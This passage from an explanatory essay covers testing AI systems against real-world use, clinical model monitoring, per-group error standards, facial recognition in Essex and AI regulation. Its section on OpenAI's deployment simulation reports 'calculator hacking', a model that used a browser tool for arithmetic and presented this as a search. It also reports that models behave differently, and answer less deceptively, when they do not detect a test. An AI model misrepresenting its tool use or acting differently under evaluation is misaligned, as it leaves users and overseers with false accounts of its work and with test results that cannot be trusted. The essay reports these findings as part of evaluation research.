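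The published distances are for the 300 candidates, but the final test has only 129 tasks. Shi and colleagues tried to preserve the mix while removing trivial edits, duplicates and tasks that depended on private files or services they could not recreate. The final test therefore has a larger share of substantial, self-contained tasks than real use, so an agent's average score on it may differ from its success rate with users.

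Rebuilding the tasks was difficult because a log records what the agent saw and did, not everything on the user's computer. AI agents reconstructed the missing files and software, then repeated the logged commands to see whether they produced the same results. In a validation study, human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed file sets. Real requests also come without an answer key, so another AI system graded the agents' work on 11 criteria. Its judgments of whether work was usable at all matched the human reference grades 93.0% of the time, about as often as those of individual human graders did.

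### Safety prompts and ordinary conversations

Developers often test safety with collections of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two of these, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 for similarity in wording to each other, but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same results, 0.19 and 0.055.

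Some of this difference must come from the variety of ordinary conversation, since two random user queries may also have little in common. But Kaur's main point doesn't depend on the size of the difference. If a model gives no harmful replies to the test prompts, the tester still can't put an upper limit on how often it gives them in use without assuming some link between the test prompts and users' requests.

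Kaur also warns that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. A benchmark can differ greatly from ordinary conversations and still resemble what attackers write, which is what its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test whether a benchmark does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

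Replacing safety benchmarks with random conversations would be a mistake. If one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attack, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A developer needs representative conversations to estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, and a separate set of attacks to estimate how often attackers succeed.

Repeated material makes either kind of test less precise. For prompts written from the same template, Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. The same correction can also apply to several conversations with one user. With ten conversations from each of 100 users and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 526 independent ones.

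### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

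The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts predicted it in 7. Those prompts also came from real conversations, but ones in which earlier models had misbehaved. Taking prompts from real use is therefore not enough if the way they are selected makes them unrepresentative.

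OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the exact rate were off by a median factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, though nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool for arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that if the software had been identical, changes in what people asked would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

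Outside researchers can use the public WildChat conversations instead of private logs. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, which supports making tests resemble current use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to tool use than for other kinds. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little tool use.

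Realistic prompts are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations. This matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to sound more like real requests. The share that a detector scored as realistic rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, and deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. But the rewriting may also have changed the task. In one case, an instruction to play an employee spreading rumours became a request for advice on how to spread them.

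Anthropic has published less detail about testing with users' conversations. Its *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises developers to make their tests mirror the tasks they expect in actual use. *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes giving selected customers early access so that they can try a model on their own work. Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to group conversations by subject without people reading them. The results have helped improve the company's safety evaluations, according to ZenML, which publishes case studies of language models in use. Anthropic also lists automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude among the evidence in an assessment of a model's alignment.

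### Clinical models before and after launch

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model scores patients as they are treated, but staff don't see the scores. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. This tests the model on the data available at the time of treatment, when some laboratory results may be late and some entries missing. A cleaned-up historical dataset may not have these gaps.

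Silent running also prevents the model from changing the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without an alert, and the model flags 60 of them. In silent running, its detection rate is 60%. After launch, the alerts lead to treatment that prevents 20 of the 60 from deteriorating, and those 20 count as false alarms. Only 80 patients now deteriorate, of whom the model flagged 40, so its measured detection rate falls to 50%.

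The hospital still has to wait for enough cases. If it sees 50 patients with sepsis a month and 10% of them belong to one group, collecting 100 cases from that group takes 20 months. A long silent period also withholds a possibly useful tool from patients, and it can't show whether staff will follow the advice. Penda's clinicians often followed advice only in part.

After an AI system is launched, a hospital needs a way to tell a real decline in its performance from chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after launch. The paper proposes two kinds of statistical test. One checks whether the patients or their data have changed, and the other checks whether the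 model's performance has fallen below a required level or by more than a tolerable amount.

Suppose a hospital requires a model to catch at least 75% of sepsis cases, and the model's true detection rate has fallen to 65%. The hospital sets an alarm for poor performance so that a model exactly at 75% would trigger it no more than 5% of the time. The alarm has about a 70% chance of detecting the decline with 100 sepsis cases, but a 23% chance with 25 cases from one group. Testing many groups separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so the hospital needs a stricter standard for each test or a method that controls errors across all of them.

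Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed. This could reveal a decline in one group even when improvement in another keeps the average from falling. Their proposals cover predictive models but not chatbots, whose users can affect the result by how they describe a problem and what they do with the answer.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalyses a trial in which people consulted language models about medical problems. It changes one feature of the original test at a time.

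| What the test measured | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to a complete case written by doctors | 95% |
| Model's answer to one message written by a patient | 83% |
| Model's answer after a conversation with a patient | 64% |
| Person's own conclusion after using the model | 34% |

People who used the models did no better than people without them. A test built from logged conversations could capture the first 31 points of the 61-point fall, which come from how patients write and converse. The other 30 depend on what people do with the answer, so researchers also need to observe their decisions. Raman and colleagues note that making the changes in a different order could divide the total differently, and that the figures may not apply elsewhere.

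OpenAI's simulation captures only part of this process. It tests the new model's next reply in a real conversation, but the earlier messages are fixed and no user responds to the new reply.

### Answers and people missing from the log

When test cases come from actual use, the correct answer is often unknown, or known only for cases the system flagged. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors find disease in 60 of the 100. The hospital then knows how many alerts were right but not how many sick patients the model missed. To estimate that, it could examine a random 90 of the 900 patients the model did not flag. If 3 have the disease, about 30 of the 900 probably do, which gives an estimated detection rate of 60 out of 90, or 67%. But with only 3 cases found among 90 patients, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 41% to 91%. Examining more unflagged patients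 would narrow the range, particularly if the hospital sampled more heavily from those with scores just below the threshold and adjusted the estimate for the uneven sampling.

When a direct measurement would take too long or cost too much, a hospital can use a substitute, such as a billing code, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes can be unreliable and may become less accurate over time. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find chatbot failures from the way users respond. This method works best when users notice the mistake.

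Logs also omit people who were never served and users who left after being served badly. They may omit failed attempts too, such as the photographs that the Thai eye-screening software rejected. Operators can reduce this problem by logging failed attempts, interviewing former users and comparing the people in the log with those the service is supposed to reach. They then need to recruit people from the missing groups and collect new cases.

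The people whose data a company may use can also differ from its other users. Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The test would therefore miss a patient who uploads a scan or chooses a temporary chat for a sensitive question. OpenAI could ask some of these users to donate conversations, though volunteers may not be typical either.

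Privacy rules can hide which group a person belongs to even when the log contains the case. A minimum group size, like the one Clio uses, protects people in small groups but may remove those groups from the results. Guessing membership from names or neighbourhoods can hide differences between groups, as it may have done in the CHARTwatch study. If two equally large groups have error rates of 2% and 10%, and the operator assigns 20% of each to the other group, the measured rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%, shrinking the gap from 8 points to 4.8. An operator could instead ask a random sample of users to state their group voluntarily, and have a separate body hold the answers and publish only group totals.

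Even a test that matches today's use can soon be out of date. People make new requests when they get new tools, and they may ask a more capable model for things they have not tried before. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although system updates may have contributed. They suggest using the most recent conversations, and Shi and colleagues designed their process so that testers can repeat it with new sessions.

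Changing the test makes scores harder to compare over time, but running the old model on the new test can solve this. Suppose the old model scored 90% on the spring test and its replacement scores 88% on the autumn test. If the old model scores 84% on the autumn test, the replacement is 4 points better on current requests. Performance appeared to decline because the autumn test is 6 points harder for the old model.

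## Deciding what a system must achieve for each group

Once an operator has measured a system's error rate for each group, someone has to decide whether those rates are good enough. They could limit the deployment-weighted error, which counts every mistake equally, or limit the worst-group error, so that results must be acceptable for every group, however small. They could weight each mistake by the harm it does. Or they could allow the system only for groups on which testers have validated it, which is called selective deployment.

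### Two systems under four standards

Suppose a hospital sees 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B each year. It can buy system X, which gets 2% of A and 12% of B wrong, or system Y, which gets 4% of A and 5% of B wrong. Staff working without either system get 8% of B wrong. The last column counts each mistake in group B as three, assuming that patients in B rarely get a second opinion.

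| Choice | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | All mistakes | Worst-group error | Mistakes weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 180 | 120 | 300 | 12% | 540 |
| Y for everyone | 360 | 50 | 410 | 5% | 510 |
| X for A, staff alone for B | 180 | 80 | 260 | 8% | 420 |
| X for A, Y for B | 180 | 50 | 230 | 5% | 330 |

If the hospital has to use one system for everyone, X has the lower average error (3.0% against 4.1%) and Y has the lower worst-group error. Y makes 70 fewer mistakes than X in group B and 180 more in group A, so it does less harm overall only if a mistake in group B is more than about 2.6 times (180/70) as harmful as one in group A.

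The hospital does best on every measure by using system X for group A and system Y for group B. It would have to pay for both systems and know which group each patient belongs to, which is easy if the groups are defined by age and much harder if they are defined by ethnicity.

Requiring only equal error rates is another option, but a bad one. A system that was wrong for 12% of each group would pass, even though it is no better than X for group B and far worse for group A. Philosophers call this levelling down. A limit on worst-group error doesn't reward it, because making group A's results worse doesn't help a system meet the limit.

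### Who has to prove what

A limit on worst-group error also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the limit is 5% and a tester has 59 cases from a group. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the system must get all 59 right. A system with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time.

If the tester must instead show that the system breaks the limit, the system has to make at least 7 mistakes in 59 cases. A system with a true error rate of 10%, twice the limit, would do so only 38% of the time. The smaller the group, the more the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The National Physical Laboratory put that burden on the critics when it called Corsight's software equitable because it found no significant difference. That seems backwards when the people who bear the errors did not choose the system.

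### Groups nobody has named

A worst-group limit protects only the groups that a tester thought to list. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating Model Performance under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose a test that doesn't need a list. The tester chooses some characteristics, such as age, hospital and scanner type, and a minimum size, such as 10% of cases. The test then looks for the highest average error in any subpopulation that those characteristics could define and that meets the minimum size.

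The tester fits a model that predicts the system's error from the chosen characteristics, then ranks the cases by predicted error and averages the predictions for the worst 10%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases have a predicted error of 40%, 100 have 15% and 850 have 2%. The overall average is 5.2%. The worst 10% consists of the 50 cases at 40% and 50 of those at 15%, so its average is 27.5%. The average for the worst 25% is 14.8%.

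Ranking the cases by actual mistakes instead would be useless. The system makes about 52 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so the "worst 5%" would be 50 of those mistakes, with an error rate of 100%. Predicting the error from characteristics separates systematically hard cases from those the system got wrong by bad luck, as long as the tester checks the predictions on cases not used to fit them.

The minimum group size is a matter of judgment. If it is set at 10%, the test could average the results of a badly served group that makes up 2% of patients with those of another 8% who fare better. The test can't detect a difference by skin tone if the data contain nothing related to skin tone, and it can't detect a group that is missing from the test data. The worst 10% may be scattered people, such as older patients at one hospital and younger ones scanned on one machine, who have no reason to think of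 themselves as a group and nobody to complain on their behalf.

### Withholding a model from some patients

If a diagnostic model works well for one group and badly for another, a hospital could use it for both, for neither, or only for the group it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend the last option in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, with examples from breast cancer and melanoma. They argue that using the model on everyone would harm the patients it misdiagnoses, while waiting until it works for everyone would let patients die who could have been saved. They want the exclusion to be temporary, with hospitals telling excluded patients about the model's poorer performance for their group, offering them other services and urgently collecting the missing data.

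Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) discuss selective deployment in *Generalization—a key challenge for responsible AI in patient-facing clinical applications*, again using breast cancer as an example. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) respond in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* that the debate rests on poor evidence. They accept that selective deployment may help more patients at first than withholding the model from everyone, but they expect its indirect effects to be more complicated.

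One argument against using a model only for the groups in which it performs well is that it may not be reliable for those groups either. Developers measure accuracy under the most favourable conditions the model will ever have, so a good result for one group at that stage doesn't show that the model will work for that group in the clinic. If the model also fails for another group for no good medical reason, it may be relying on shortcuts that could fail for the favoured group too at a new hospital. The benefit used to justify excluding the other group may then be much smaller than it looks.

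Gallifant and colleagues also ask which differences between groups are legitimate. Breast cancer can differ biologically between men and women, so separate models may make sense. Race is a social and legal category, and a difference in accuracy by race may reflect unequal care in the past. A hospital that excludes patients by race would have to decide who belongs to the excluded group, including whether people of mixed ancestry do, even though race may have little to do with the disease.

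Excluding a group can entrench a model's poor performance on that group. If doctors use the model only on group A, its developer receives corrections and follow-up results only from group A, so the next version improves only for that group. Something similar happens when users leave because a system serves them badly, but here the hospital has excluded them.

Silent running addresses much of this objection, because it lets the hospital collect the missing results for group B without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. Gallifant and colleagues recommend such periods for all clinical models. Selective deployment is easier to defend when combined with silent running and a review date, because a "temporary" exclusion may never end if nobody has to collect the data needed to end it.

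Excluding group B protects its members only if they are better served without the model. In the table they are, because staff alone have an error rate of 8%, compared with 12% for X.

### Letting the model abstain

A hospital could also use a selective classifier, a model that gives each prediction a confidence score and answers only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the patient is passed to a doctor. This works case by case and needs no information about groups.

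Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Abstaining reliably raised average accuracy on the cases the models still answered. It often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy, and it lowered that group's accuracy on one dataset, where the task was to classify hair colour in photographs.

They explain why in an account for the Stanford AI Lab, using the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain yet, who are the ones most in need of a diagnosis. Because their X-rays show no drain, the model classifies them as healthy with high confidence and so doesn't abstain.

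Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have untreated fluid:

| Patients | Right and wrong, no abstaining | Right and wrong, with abstaining | Passed to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated fluid | 40 and 60 | 15 and 45 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 810 and 90 | 720 and 30 | 150 |

When the model can abstain, its average accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 85% to 91%. Accuracy falls from 40% to 25% for patients with untreated fluid and rises from 90% to 96% for everyone else. The researchers prove that, for many common distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model starts at 50% or above for that group and lowers it otherwise.

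But accuracy on answered cases leaves out the patients who went to a doctor. If the doctor diagnoses all of them correctly, the mistakes among patients with untreated fluid fall from 60 to 45, so abstaining helps them too. The gap in error rates per patient shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 42, although the ratio of the two rates grows from 6 to 13.5. Abstaining can therefore be worthwhile even when it widens the gap the researchers measured. It does more harm if staff trust the model's remaining answers more because they know it abstains when unsure.

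The chest X-ray dataset also exaggerates the problem, because the researchers selected images to strengthen the link between drains and fluid. The most promising remedy they found was to start with a model that is about equally accurate for each group. Abstaining then raised accuracy at roughly the same rate for each group. They trained such a model with group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among the groups. This method requires someone to name the groups and label every training example by group.

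### Why Essex Police stopped scanning

Essex Police is a rare example of an operator that paused its use of a system because it performed differently across groups. It had commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test its Corsight cameras, with 188 actors walking past police vans in Chelmsford. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the cameras identified only about half of the people on the watchlist. The cameras identified Black actors significantly more often than actors from other ethnic groups, and men more often than women.

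By the usual measure, the software worked best for Black people. But a missed match, which is an error for the police, may benefit the wanted person who goes undetected. One of the researchers pointed out that Black offenders who passed the cameras were more likely to be caught than other offenders. A limit on misses in the worst-performing group would have required the force to get better at finding people in the groups it missed most. This would equalise the chance of being caught by raising it for people who were not Black.

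False matches were very rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors. If each false match were independent and equally likely to involve any actor, the chance of four or more involving Black actors would be about 4%. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither of its two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

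Accounts differ on why Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator, the ICO. The force says it paused because of the Cambridge results, and the ICO confirms that the pause came before its audit. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the ICO said in its audit document that the force had to reduce the risks before continuing.

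The National Physical Laboratory's results arrived three months after the Cambridge study. Biometric Update reports that, at a threshold of 55, the software found 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of White men, a difference the laboratory did not consider statistically significant. Both studies found the same group easiest to recognise, so their results are broadly consistent. The force also asked its supplier for improvements and took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser and a local ethics committee, then settled on a threshold of 55.

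The adviser informally weighted errors by severity when he considered that threshold. Lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist but raise false alarms by 0.23%, and he thought this was not necessarily worthwhile. The two percentages apply to very different numbers of people. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If both figures are percentage points, the lower threshold would find an average of about 0.3 more people on the watchlist and produce 46 more false alarms. The false alarm figure probably comes from the laboratory's largest watchlist, of 180,000 people. With a list a tenth of that size, there would be about 5 extra false alarms instead of 46.

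Scanning resumed in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary of a company announcement, the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests, with no false matches. At the laboratory's rates, one would expect about six false matches with a watchlist of 1,800 and about 62 with one of 18,000. The supplier's updates may have helped, or the watchlists may have been small. Officers took no action on 30 of the 173 alerts, and the company does not explain in the announcement how the force established that none of those 30 was false.

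The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of watchlists. Essex Police does not normally record the demographics of its watchlists, on the grounds that it fills them using only crime data and intelligence. It would therefore have the same difficulty as the Met in explaining an imbalance in false alerts.

### What the rules require

The main EU and US rules mostly require developers and operators to use suitable data, measure performance and take reasonable precautions. They do not set a maximum error rate for each group or otherwise define an acceptable result.

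The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on representative testing. Its *Article 10* requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on which the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. Developers must also look for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the predictive policing loop.

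"Sufficiently representative" could mean that groups appear in the test in proportion to use, which suits the deployment-weighted average, or that each group has enough cases to measure its own error rate. As the police database example showed, a test can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. The article's reference to groups of people supports the second reading, but it sets no minimum number of cases.

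Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes developers declare that level and the metrics they used. Article 13 also makes them report performance for the groups on which the system is meant to be used, but only "when appropriate". A developer could report a high average accuracy and argue that reporting results by group was not appropriate.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as many uses in policing and hiring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

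A developer that follows those standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The standards could also define "sufficiently representative" in terms a tester can check. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

The amendment helps testers more immediately by widening the circumstances in which organisations that build or use AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and have safeguards. A hospital that can't compare error rates between ethnic groups because it holds no data on ethnicity would have a firmer legal basis for collecting it.

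The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers of AI-enabled devices test them on data that represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no limit on how much results may differ between subgroups. Many devices reach the market because their developers show that they are about as safe and effective as an existing device, so a new device could share the existing one's weakness and still compare well with it.

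The US health nondiscrimination rule of 2024 forbids hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients' care. Luan and colleagues' liability model is based on this rule. Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The compliance date for both duties was 1 May 2025. But a tool can have unequal error rates without using any of these inputs. A chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image may miss disease more often in Black patients, and a provider that searched only for the listed inputs would overlook it. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the unequal error rates.

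For biometric systems, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets out how to measure and report differences in performance between demographic groups. It makes results easier to compare but leaves others to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The UK police limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces protects small groups poorly if a force applies it only to the average. For example, if the false alert rate is 0.9% for a tenth of a crowd and 0.01% for everyone else, the average is 0.099%. That is within the 0.1% limit, although the smaller group's rate is nine times the limit.

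The order that settled the Rite Aid case goes further because it includes a duty to stop. The FTC announced a five-year ban on the company's use of face recognition for surveillance. If Rite Aid used any other biometric system to flag customers as security risks, it had to add safeguards and stop using the system if it could not control the risks to consumers. The order requires tests before launch and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions that resemble actual use, including a check on whether error rates differ between demographic groups. These terms bind only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025 and so probably never ran the tests.

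Requirements for each group are hardest to set for general-purpose models, because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, therefore argue against fixed targets, such as requiring the selection rate for every group to be at least 80% of the rate for any other. They want model suppliers to disclose whom they serve, and businesses that build products on those models to share information about users and test for unfairness in context. They concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability. A clinic that learns from Anthropic's table that a small model's score in Yoruba is 87% of its score in English still has to decide whether that is good enough for its patients.
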